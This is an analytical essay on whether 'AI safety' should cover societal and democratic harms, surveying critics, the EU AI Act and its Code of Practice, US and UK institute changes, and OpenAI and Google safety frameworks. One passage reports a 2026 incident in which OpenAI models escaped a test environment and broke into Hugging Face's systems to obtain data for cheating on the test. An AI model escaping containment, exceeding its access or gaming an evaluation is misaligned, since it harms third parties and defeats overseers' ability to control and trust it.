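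Small uncertainties multiply along such a chain. Suppose that an AI system would damage a parliament only if four things happened in turn, and that experts put the chance of each, given the ones before it, between 20% and 60%. The chance of all four is then between 0.16% and about 13%, an 81-fold difference. A minister might ban the system if the chance were 13% but ignore the risk if it were 0.16%.

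Researchers can also study institutions directly once people are using AI, though some of the damage may have happened by then. Fearnley and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the challenges "intractable", but they have a good case against requiring a precise estimate of systemic harm before every release. A safety process could require developers to look for warning signs and keep monitoring after release, without requiring them to estimate the probability that a democracy will decline.

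### Too many meanings and too many jobs

Fearnley and colleagues also worry that a broad definition would overload safety engineering and leave the term vague. They quote John Tasioulas's remark about "all values under the sun", but the rest of the comment, in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), is more ambivalent. Tasioulas hoped that stretching "safety" was an admission that the focus on existential risk had been "unduly restrictive". Tasioulas also thought politicians might have wanted a fairly neutral word that different factions could gather under.

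Brent Mittelstadt, another Oxford professor, made the opposite complaint about the same summit, saying that it had defined safety narrowly around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism. Both could be right, because Tasioulas was discussing the text of the declaration and Mittelstadt was discussing the summit's focus, and governments often endorse many values in a declaration while working on only a few.

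*The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) makes an objection that is more about organisations. It uses a comparison with America's workplace safety agency to argue that no agency or profession could pay attention to every possible effect of AI. On this view, the people who stop criminals from making bioweapons with AI probably should not also decide how ethnically diverse AI-generated pictures are.

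Suppose a government institute has 24 testers, and a credible test for any one hazard takes at least five people. With three hazards to cover, the institute can give each one eight testers. If politicians add nine more hazards but no more money, an even split gives each hazard two testers, too few to test for any of them credibly. The director could avoid this by setting priorities, but would then have to tell the supporters of eight or more hazards that theirs will get no credible test this year.

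A broad field can divide its work among specialists. Medicine covers both broken bones and depression, but different doctors treat them. Albergotti's point is more of a problem for Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who want AI companies to merge their "ethics" and "safety" teams. A merged team would still need specialists, and someone would have to protect their time.

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told Albergotti that people should be more precise: "If you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes." Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, similarly wanted different names for preventing that and for making sure that banks' AI systems lend fairly. This is good advice for anyone drafting a rule, but it doesn't favour the narrow definition, because extinction risk also has a precise name, and if everyone followed Aguirre's advice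 strictly, nobody would need the phrase "AI safety".

Alondra Nelson, who co-wrote the case for a sociotechnical approach with Seth Lazar, disputed that anyone was broadening the term. Nelson told Albergotti that academic researchers, and then "trust and safety" teams at technology companies, had always defined safety broadly. According to Nelson, Britain's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow existing work to technical questions about advanced future systems, while the American approach kept the older meaning. Nelson's examples were young people's mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers.

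People have long worked on a wide range of harms from algorithms, but many did not call this work AI safety. Albergotti writes that, for most of the preceding decade, a small group worried about catastrophe used the phrase, while people who studied bias and surveillance saw themselves as working in other fields. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who favour the broad definition, agree that the catastrophic one is as old as the phrase. The British institute is also an awkward example for Nelson, since its founding document listed bias, discrimination and influence on democracy among its concerns. But a definition's age is a weak reason to keep it; engineers, for example, once left pollution out of "safety" and were right to change their minds.

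### Whether a broad definition makes safety partisan

Another worry came up at a March 2024 meeting of the committee that advises the White House on AI. An attendee told Albergotti that the broad definition mixed political subjects, such as content moderation, with nonpolitical ones, such as bioweapons. Conservatives might therefore come to see all of AI safety as "woke AI". Google's Gemini had recently depicted America's founding fathers as Black, and some advocates feared that such incidents would hurt the whole movement. Voters who disliked the pictures might reject a bioweapons test because it was also called AI safety.

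By that summer the meaning of "AI safety" was disputed. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* compared the phrase to "election integrity", which everyone claims to support but defines differently. Elon Musk was leading an effort to make it mean removing the guardrails that stop AI from saying offensive things, which is a kind of safety to people who think censorship is more dangerous than hate speech.

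The dispute moved into government in 2025. In February, Vice President JD Vance said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", and Axios (2025) reported that the Trump administration was targeting the US AI Safety Institute in its mass firings of probationary staff. Britain renamed its institute the same month and, according to Fortune (2025), said the institute would no longer work on bias or AI-fuelled disinformation. In March, according to Biometric Update, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the American institute, told its partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives.

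In June the American institute dropped "Safety" from its name and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The centre was to test for "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A year later NIST also dropped "Safety" from the name of its AI research consortium and restarted the consortium's group on chemical and biological security. FedScoop described the renaming as part of the same shift under Trump.

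These events partly support the prediction. Work on bias and fairness lost official favour while work on cyberattacks and weapons kept it, as one would expect if contested values attract partisan attacks. The word "safety" also disappeared from the names of bodies that kept testing for dangers almost everyone recognises.

It is harder to show that the broad definition caused this. Vance thought that caution would make America lose a technological race, an objection that applies to a bioweapons test as much as to a fairness test. Lutnick attacked regulation as well as censorship. An administration with these views might have dropped the word "safety" however narrowly earlier officials had defined it. NIST's instruction also suggests that separate names would not protect separate subjects, since NIST told scientists to remove "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" too.

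Not every safety measure has become partisan, either. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presents the new centre as continuing the old institute's core mission, with support from both parties. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the same administration published a set of voluntary commitments to AI safety practices in September 2026. By December the word "safety" was back in use too. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

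Limiting safety to physical harm would not keep politics out either, since guns and vaccines are also politically contested. And addressing some wider harms has support from both parties, as Nelson said of the examples about young people, fraud and workers. Democratic legitimacy is likely to be among the hardest cases. If a rule required developers to stop their models from undermining trust in elections, an official would have to decide which complaints about an election were disinformation and which were fair criticism, and the party that had just lost would probably object to that official's decisions.

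### Turning political questions into technical ones

Other critics fear the reverse, that "safety" will take the politics out of questions that ought to stay political. Chen draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. The Truman administration promised Black Americans a "right to safety" from "lawless violence" by white mobs. According to Murakawa, this wording also made the state's own "lawful" violence seem legitimate. The aim shifted from ending violence to modernising the police, and reformers argued about whether officials followed proper procedures when arresting, imprisoning or executing people.

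Chen thinks AI policy could go the same way. Campaigners who object to constant surveillance, or to employers' growing power over workers, may only be able to demand another audit.

Suppose a benefits office uses AI to choose claimants for fraud investigations in two districts, each with 10,000 honest claimants. The system wrongly picks 800 honest claimants in the poorer district and 200 in the richer one. Auditors call this unfair and therefore unsafe. The developer adjusts the system until it wrongly picks 500 in each district, and it passes the next audit. The office is still investigating 1,000 honest people, and nobody has had to defend the decision to investigate people because an AI system picked them.

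Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede that safety research largely assumes the outcomes it studies are harmful and measurable, and that work questioning either assumption often falls outside the field. Arguments about who should hold power usually question such assumptions.

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, is less hostile to the word "safety" and calls it a "boundary object", an idea that different groups can share without agreeing on exactly what it means. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights counted discrimination as a safety problem, while California's SB 1047, a bill then close to passing, concentrated on mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could satisfy either document and fail the other. Wang wants people to keep asking "safety for whom?" and suggests some non-technical measures, including stronger employment law and bans on certain uses of AI.

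In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) object to treating risk as something inside a model. Their example is an incident from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get data that would help them cheat on the test. The press wrote about a "rogue" agent. An independent investigation described several human decisions that had contributed, but treated OpenAI's governance as outside its scope. Domino and Weedon argue that this way of thinking leaves risk to the laboratories and their technical experts, and sidelines questions about rights, accountability and remedies. They want human rights to be central to discussions of AI risk but, unlike Chen, do not ask people to resist a broad political banner.

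A narrower definition would not solve this problem, since the Hugging Face incident was about computer security, which such a definition would still cover. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) find the same problem in military AI, where the harms are physical. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy technologists should only estimate the risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI laboratories and safety organisations of taking over that decision.

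Chen's history shows how the language of safety can narrow a political movement's demands, but it is one case from a very different field. A parliament can order an audit of the benefits office's system and also debate whether the office should use it. The danger is that politicians will treat the audit as a reason to skip the debate. NIST provides a small sign of this. Its renamed consortium still has a group working on misinformation, but the group treats it as one of several technical weaknesses to fix so that intelligence analysts can rely on language models.

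### Objections to the word, to institutions and to the harms

Some of these objections are about the term "AI safety" and would be resolved if everyone dropped it and gave each concern its own name. Aguirre and Yudkowsky would have what they asked for, and the stretched concept Tasioulas describes would be gone. The change would only partly address the worry about partisanship. A bioweapons test would no longer share a label with an argument about pictures of the founding fathers, but the parties would still fight about bias.

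Albergotti's comparison with the workplace safety agency would apply even after the change, because somebody would still have to divide the staff and budget. The fears of Chen and of Domino and Weedon would also remain, since auditors can take over a question of justice under any name. These objections are about institutions. Although Albergotti wants to protect technical work from politics and Chen wants the reverse, both might accept an arrangement in which the people who test for bioweapons do not also settle disputes about fairness or power.

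Of the arguments for a narrower definition, only the claim that systemic harms are untestable concerns the harms themselves, and it is about how much anyone can know rather than whether the harms matter. Moving them from safety to ethics, as Fearnley and colleagues suggest, would not make them easier to measure. An ethics office responsible for protecting elections would face the same range of 0.16% to 13%, and could do less about it unless it had the power to delay a release.

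## How laws and governments draw the line

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products, to assess and reduce the models' "systemic risks". Legislators, companies and campaigners then argued for months over whether the risks developers had to examine included threats to democracy.

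### Safety and harm in the AI Act

The Act's 68 definitions, listed on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, include the engineers' formula for risk, but none defines "harm". The European Parliament and Council, which passed the Act, described harm in a recital as "material or immaterial, including physical, psychological, societal or economic". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law that set out its reasons but create no duties of their own. This description is close to the breadth Harding and Kirk-Giannini want.

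The Act uses "safety" much more narrowly. Its stated purpose is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and legislators put democracy and the rule of law under fundamental rights. The term "safety component" helps decide whether AI inside a product such as a lift or a toy has to meet strict requirements. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, tied this term more firmly to the health and safety of people and property. Software that stops a lift door from closing on someone's hand is a safety component, but software that shortens the wait for the lift counts only if its failure could hurt somebody.

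A lawyer could therefore describe election manipulation as a harm under the Act, and as a risk that developers must reduce, without calling it a safety matter. Yet the EU's detailed guidance on such risks is in a chapter called "Safety and Security". European legislators and experts have extended duties to cover societal effects, but they have not agreed on what to call those effects.

### What makes a risk "systemic"

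Article 3(65) of the Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the company that trains a model to the businesses that build products on it.

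Safety is only one of the five things on that list. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page shows that the examples legislators gave included negative effects on democratic processes and disinformation that threatens democratic values, alongside major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors.

"Democratic processes" is narrower than democratic legitimacy. An election can run smoothly even if citizens stop believing that the winners answer to them. That loss of belief would fit better under "the society as a whole", which the Act does not define.

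Neither the definition nor the recital mentions families. The recital mentions communities twice, as possible victims of bias and discrimination and as places that a chain reaction of failures could affect. It does not mention ties between neighbours or the health of local associations.

Harm to family life can still be covered as a matter of fundamental rights, because Article 7 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees respect for private and family life. A child protection office that wrongly separated children from their parents because it relied on a faulty AI system would interfere with that right. Article 7 would be much harder to apply to a father who talks to a chatbot every evening instead of to his children, because he has chosen to do so and the right mainly protects families from interference by others.

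### Whether democratic harm is a "serious incident"

Developers of models with systemic risk also have to report serious incidents. The Act's definition covers an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
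- serious harm to property or the environment

The list goes beyond the American military's definition of a mishap because it includes rights. It still leaves out elections, public trust and society as a whole, so a developer could be required to assess a risk before release but not to report the damage if it happened.

The clause on rights would cover some election cases, because the Charter protects the right to vote in European Parliament elections. If an electoral office used AI to clean up its register and wrongly removed 3,000 eligible voters before such an election, it would probably have breached an obligation that protects a fundamental right. A forged recording that persuaded 3,000 people to stay at home would be a harder case, because those people could still have voted and the forger might have broken only national election law.

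The town council's unread letters would clearly fall outside the definition. Elsewhere, the Act recognises people's "collective interests" in its definition of a "widespread infringement" that affects several countries. But such an infringement also requires an act or omission contrary to EU law, and residents break no law by sending a polite letter. A definition that depends on someone breaching a duty can easily miss aggregate harm.

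### How democracy moved on and off the compulsory list

The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which developers can choose to follow to show they are meeting their legal obligations. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, which took nine months. Their hardest task was to turn a broad legal definition into a list of risks that every developer of a covered model would have to examine.

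The first draft had six categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models, objected to most of them. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) argued that the draft favoured remote dangers that large developers already had policies on. It considered large-scale harm more likely to come from accidents, such as a public office relying on an unsuitable model to decide who gets unemployment benefits.

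Hugging Face thought that persuasion depended too much on context for anyone to evaluate or reduce it usefully at the level of a model. It preferred independent research into how people use AI to having developers test their models for political manipulation. Hugging Face was partly representing smaller developers, who would also find shared research cheaper than running elaborate tests of their own. Even so, its objection shows that someone can take societal effects seriously and still doubt that a model's developer should be the one to measure them.

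The second draft, which the European Commission dates to 19 December 2024, split the risks into two tiers. Developers had to address the first, which included nuclear risks and loss of oversight. The second, "additional risks for consideration", included risks to infrastructure, fundamental rights and public security. Critics complained that the experts had invented a ranking that was not in the Act.

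The third draft came out on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its compulsory list had only four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Risks to fundamental rights and democracy moved to an optional list. Developers were to consider these risks if they were reasonably foreseeable, and to examine them further only if they were specific to high-impact capabilities.

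The experts accepted that the optional risks were serious, but thought they were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, disagreed. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025; GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) pointed out that developers could now skip two steps for optional risks that were required for compulsory ones: stating what level of risk would be unacceptable, and having a process for withholding a model that reached it. Outside assessors might not catch the omission either, because their job was to examine the risks that the developer had identified.

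Campaigners also wrote to the Commission to protest that the draft had downgraded child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, and fundamental rights (CDT, *Civil society's urgent warning*, 2025).

A March 2025 letter from eight of the Act's negotiators carried more weight. The signatories included the European Parliament's lead negotiator and the former Spanish minister who had represented the national governments. The members of parliament who signed came from centre-right, centre-left, liberal and green groups. The eight wrote that they had never intended to make the assessment of risks to democracy voluntary, and argued that only the legislature could make such a basic change to the law. They worried, for example, that a leading developer might adopt extreme political positions or that its model might help a foreign government interfere in an election.

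The letter had backing from a range of parties, which is some evidence that putting democracy on a list of AI risks need not divide politicians along party lines. However, it is easier to agree that developers should assess risks to democracy than to agree, after a close election, on whether a particular model did any damage.

### Which risks are "specific" to advanced models

The dispute was largely about the opening words of the definition, which describe a systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The experts took this to mean that the risk itself must arise from frontier capabilities. The negotiators thought the experts had confused the question of which models the rules cover with the question of which risks the developers of those models must assess. On the negotiators' reading, once the rules cover a model, its developer must deal with all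 the large-scale risks it poses, including those that weaker models also pose.

The wording favors the experts, because "specific to" describes the risk and not the model. Their critics can point to the recital, which says that systemic risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. Older models can also produce many of the things it lists, including disinformation and discrimination, and legislators would have had little reason to list them if the narrow reading were obviously right. But a recital can only help to interpret an article, not replace it.

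There is also a practical case for the narrow reading. If every model can cause a harm, restricting only the best ones may achieve little. For example, a ministry might receive 10,000 AI-written responses to a consultation, 6,000 from a new model and 4,000 from older ones. If the new model's developer blocked mass letter-writing and 90% of the model's users switched to an older one, the ministry would still receive 9,400 responses. If only 20% switched, it would receive 5,200.

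The result depends on people's habits, which the definition does not mention. Determined campaigners will probably switch to other models, so a rule for the newest ones would not stop them. Ordinary users may stay with whatever is already on their phones. For harm from ordinary use, a model's popularity may therefore matter more than whether it is the most capable. CDT similarly argues that developers should look at the scale of a model's impact as well as its new abilities.

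CDT also argued that some risks to rights meet even the narrow test. It cited research which found that larger models could be more prejudiced against speakers of African American English even as they understood the dialect better. If so, discrimination can grow with capability, and developers can't assume that a more capable model will be fairer.

When the Commission published the final Code in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter said in a statement that they had assumed the obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). The experts warned that hundreds of models could pass this threshold within a few years, many of them no longer near the frontier. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*,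 an online copy of the text, includes their statement.

They also worried about staffing, and wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and hire much faster. A unit of that size could assign ten people to each company if it supervised 10 companies, but only one person to every two companies if it supervised 200.

This is a good reason to cover few companies, but a weaker reason to give them a short list of risks. The Commission could supervise ten developers and still require each to study its model's effects on elections. That would take more staff than the short list does, though far fewer than supervising hundreds of companies. The experts also needed their reading of "specific to", or confidence that other laws would deal with the problem, to justify leaving democracy off the compulsory list.

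### What the final Code covers

The critics got part of what they wanted. The appendix to the final Code lists five types of risk, taken from the Act: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It also gives examples that developers "will draw upon" when they list possible systemic risks for each model. These include democratic processes, public mental health, freedom of expression, discrimination and the concentration of power.

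Developers then decide which of the possible risks are systemic. To qualify, a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, so the narrow reading still applies at this stage. Developers must always analyse the same four risks as in the third draft, without applying this test. The description of one of these, harmful manipulation, mentions democracy. Harmful manipulation means the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personal targeting, and the Code adds that a model's capabilities for this "could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights".

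A developer that followed the Code might treat some cases as follows:

| Case | Where it fits in the Code | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign uses a new model to hold long, personalised conversations with millions of voters, who think they are talking to a person | Harmful manipulation | Analyse the risk for every covered model |
| A chatbot gives voters the wrong polling date by mistake | Risks to democratic processes | Consider it, but perhaps drop it because older models make the same mistake |
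| Honest AI-written letters swamp councils across Europe | Risks to democratic processes | Consider it, but perhaps drop it because older models write good letters |
| A companion chatbot leaves many teenagers depressed | Risks to public mental health | Consider it, and analyse it if the model's advanced capabilities are responsible |
| Contented users of a companion chatbot see less of their families | No example fits, though "society as a whole" might | Nothing specific, unless the developer raises the issue itself |

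The Code deals best with intended harm. Its manipulation category requires a strategy, so it fits harm caused by a propagandist better than harm caused by a chatbot's mistakes or by thousands of well-meaning residents. Even so, the compulsory list includes a political harm that can occur without any injury, which a definition of safety limited to physical and psychological harm would exclude.

The appendix does not mention family life. It comes closest when it lists a vulnerable "social environment" among the things that can make a risk worse. Elsewhere, the Code suggests that developers interview people or consult communities about a model's effects. Developers could use these methods to study friendship or parenting, but the Code does not instruct them to.

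European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) welcomed the references to democratic processes and manipulation but called them too vague. The organisation claimed that the appendix mentions risks to democracy only under manipulation, but the list of examples mentions them too. Its main complaint is still valid, because an example that developers may consider and then drop protects elections much less than a category they must always analyse.

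It proposed a separate category for "civic discourse and electoral processes", which included messages that discourage people from voting, fake election records, smear campaigns against civic groups and hidden use of AI by public authorities. Listing specific threats would make it harder for a developer to cover the subject with a general paragraph about "democracy". But developers don't control everything on the list. A company can test whether its model will forge an official results sheet, but it cannot make a government tell citizens how a benefits office uses the model. A duty on the government would deal with that more directly.

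The organisation also objected to how the Code was drafted. Only 11% of participants represented civil society, while nearly half came from industry, and short deadlines made it hard for small groups to contribute. These figures matter to the question of who is entitled to accept a risk, because the people who bear risks to elections were a small minority of the participants. They do not show that companies wrote the list of risks.

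Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) were more positive about the safety chapter as a whole. They judged that it went far beyond existing industry practice and could improve safety if enough companies adopted it. This view is compatible with the criticism about democracy, because a demanding process can still cover only a narrow list of risks.

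### Whether other EU laws fill the gap

The experts' claim that other laws handle these risks better is easiest to test on elections. Under the AI Act, a system is "high-risk", and so faces strict requirements, if it is "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or how people vote. This class excludes tools that only help organise a campaign. The European Partnership for Democracy thinks the word "intended" makes the rule too weak. A general image generator can produce a fake video of a candidate the day before a vote, but its developer can truthfully say it was built for other purposes.

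The Act also bans some manipulative systems outright, but the ban is hard to apply because it requires proof of significant harm and of a direct causal link between the system and that harm. Anyone using it against a voter-targeting system would have to show what the targeting did to voters, and the same messages might have persuaded some people, annoyed others and had no effect on the rest.

CDT found a more general gap between models and the systems built on them. Most of the Act's protections for rights apply to systems, and a risky model can end up inside a system that falls in no regulated class. Even when the system is high-risk, its developer only has to manage risks that it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or better information. A small company that builds a voting guide on someone else's model can't retrain the model. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared models to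 car engines in arguing for rules on them. The comparison fits this problem because a garage that sells cars can't correct a fault in an engine's design.

The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, comes closest to what the critics wanted. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU to assess their effects on civic discourse, elections, fundamental rights, children and well-being, as well as the spread of illegal content. Because of that threshold, these duties would cover a chatbot inside a search engine with 50 million users but not the same model in an independent app with 30 million, although people might ask both the same questions about the same election.

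The law has also had problems in practice. According to CDT, an early analysis found that the platforms' first risk reports focused on what users post and covered risks from the design of the services less. That is a poor precedent for AI, because the company's own product generates the text.

So the experts were partly right. EU law requires large technology companies to assess damage to elections, though it doesn't call that damage a safety harm. But the protection depends on how big a service is and what its maker intended, and it leaves gaps that a compulsory category in the Code would have narrowed.

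### Amendments and enforcement up to late 2026

The rules on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Most of the Act's remaining provisions were due to follow in August 2026, but that July the Parliament and Council passed the Digital Omnibus, which changed the timetable and some of the rules.

Legislators left the definitions of systemic risk and serious incident unchanged. They therefore neither adopted nor ruled out the critics' reading of "specific to", and did not add damage to democracy to the incidents that developers have to report.

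EU lawmakers delayed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk election systems by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay covers every use on the Act's high-risk list, and lawmakers adopted it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Elections before December 2027 will take place without those requirements.

The Parliament and Council also added bans on selling or using AI systems to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The ban on selling applies even to a general image generator if it can readily produce such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. In a 2025 letter, campaigners had accused the Code's third draft of downgrading these two harms, among other harms. The letter may not have caused the change, since legislators pointed to the spread of "nudification"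 apps.

Legislators justified the bans by citing lasting psychological harm to victims, violations of dignity and privacy, and the danger of making sexual violence against children seem normal. The last is a societal effect, but it did not have to justify the bans alone, because each image also has an identifiable victim. A forged video that misleads voters may have no identifiable victim. This helps explain why legislators could ban the sexual images quickly while the dispute over AI's effects on democracy remained unresolved.

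The Omnibus gave the Commission the added responsibility of supervising AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that count as one themselves. Legislators justified this partly by the services' potential to cause "complex and large societal harms". The first check on such a system will normally be the risk assessment under the Digital Services Act, which explicitly covers elections and could matter more for the most popular chatbots than anything in the Code.

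Legislators described codes of practice as having "limited legal effect", and following one does not create a legal presumption that a company has obeyed the Act. Meta refused to sign the Code. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's obligations and show in some other way that it has done so, but it avoids the Code's particular list of risks, and with it the duty to analyse manipulation. European Partnership for Democracy therefore went too far when it took Meta's refusal as proof that companies can opt out without consequence.

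Companies that did sign are still working out what that duty involves. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a Commission-run taskforce of signatories discussed harmful manipulation at its third meeting, as well as how to forecast when models will reach dangerous levels of capability.

### Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States have defined what counts as AI safety mainly through the remits of government institutes, which either government can change without passing a law. Both narrowed them in 2025, and Britain's institute, which had listed influence on democracy among its concerns, became the AI Security Institute.

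These decisions changed what government scientists study but did not directly change what companies must do, because neither institute was a regulator. The experts behind the EU's Code, who cited the British institute as a model for recruiting technical staff, observed that it "does not even have regulation to enforce". A British developer whose chatbot misled voters would have had no more legal duty to the institute in 2023, when democracy was on its list, than in 2025.

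A political shift has less immediate effect in the EU, because the Parliament and the Council would have to vote to remove "the society as a whole" from the definition of systemic risk. The Commission could still narrow the rules in practice by choosing what to enforce. In 2025, the Code's drafters proposed that it do this by publishing enforcement priorities that would limit the obligations to risks specific to the most advanced models.

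## How AI companies draw the line

Companies still make most decisions about when to release an AI model. The leading developers have published frameworks that name certain dangerous capabilities and set out what the company must do before releasing a model that has them. They address other risks through terms of use or instructions about how a model should behave. These rules can strictly limit what users and the model may do, but they rarely commit the company to withholding a model.

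### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and models that act autonomously. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), drops persuasion and tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself.

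If a model reaches the "High" threshold in a tracked category, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing it. At the "Critical" threshold, the company also needs safeguards during development. A group of senior staff makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.

To earn a place on the list, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria. One of them is severity: the harm must kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Two societal effects might fare as follows:

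| OpenAI's criterion | A foreign government uses chatbots to swing an election | A companion chatbot leaves many users with fewer friends |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: there is an identifiable path to severe harm | Yes, if the new government would do great damage | Hard to identify |
| Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for harm | Partly, through persuasion experiments | Partly, through long studies of users |
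| Severe: the harm reaches the threshold of deaths, injuries or money | Only through what the new government does | Probably not |
| Net new: nobody could do it on that scale, or at that cost, with the tools of 2021 | Perhaps, if AI makes it much cheaper | Perhaps |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is felt at once, or nobody can feasibly repair it | Perhaps, since the result may stand for years | No, if people can rebuild their friendships |

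Severity is the hardest requirement for both to meet. Under this definition, a stolen election counts as severe only if it causes deaths or economic harm, no matter how many citizens lose their say.

OpenAI said that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, and that many of them "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its work on labelling the origin of AI-generated content and its support for state laws on the subject. OpenAI now handles persuasion through its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

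OpenAI does not apply its argument about societal solutions to biology, which weakens the argument. Under its framework, if a model reaches the Critical biological threshold, OpenAI is to stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and also to contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness. A risk can need action from the whole of society and still justify holding back a model. The good uses of persuasion, such as encouraging people to get vaccinated, don't settle the matter either, because OpenAI tracks biological and cyber capabilities while acknowledging that they also have good uses.

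The argument from severity is more consistent. OpenAI wants to give the gravest risks attention in proportion to their size, and it says its other safety work covers lesser harms. But the framework has a second tier, for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm and need more research before OpenAI can track them. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks there in 2025, but not persuasion. So the framework no longer commits OpenAI even to develop better tests of persuasion, although the company says it continues to study the subject.

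In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, because with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's testing and safeguards, OpenAI encrypted copies of the model, monitored its use of tools and paused internal work that did not comply with the new rules. The framework would not have triggered any of these measures if OpenAI had instead found that Astra was unusually good at changing voters' minds.

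OpenAI may change its framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after the breach of Hugging Face's systems. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still assessed models in the same three categories.

### Google's threshold for manipulation

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks that its own framework covers. Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold for this risk if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale". Google measures the additional harm against a world without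 generative AI.

Once a model reaches the threshold, the responsible staff must develop safeguards, test them and write a safety case. Google may release the model only after an internal body decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. A political harm can therefore delay or block a release, at least on paper. Google gives no figure for "severe", so it can decide for itself whether to count damage to an election that kills nobody.

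Google's manipulation threshold covers only misuse, so it would apply to a propagandist who uses a chatbot to mislead voters but not to a chatbot that misleads them by mistake. Google calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. In 2026 the company introduced a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. This tier covers weapons of mass destruction and the danger that a model might undermine human control, but not manipulation. A model that could sway a few local elections might therefore fall below the only threshold for manipulation.

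Google recommends weaker protection against theft for a highly manipulative model than for one that can fully automate AI research. It reasons that manipulation causes harm more slowly and that society can defend itself. This is sensible where a free press and an active electoral commission can expose a campaign in time, but less so where the manipulator controls the press and the commission.

When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, Google may also consider what other companies' models can already do. Suppose propagandists using rival models mislead 1 million voters, and Google's new model would let them mislead another 50,000. Google might accept that 5% increase because it is small. If companies reason the same way about ten releases in a row, and each adds 50,000, the number of misled voters rises by half. This is aggregate harm, as in the example of the letters to the council.

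OpenAI has a similar but stricter provision for its tracked categories. It may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if relaxing them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor.

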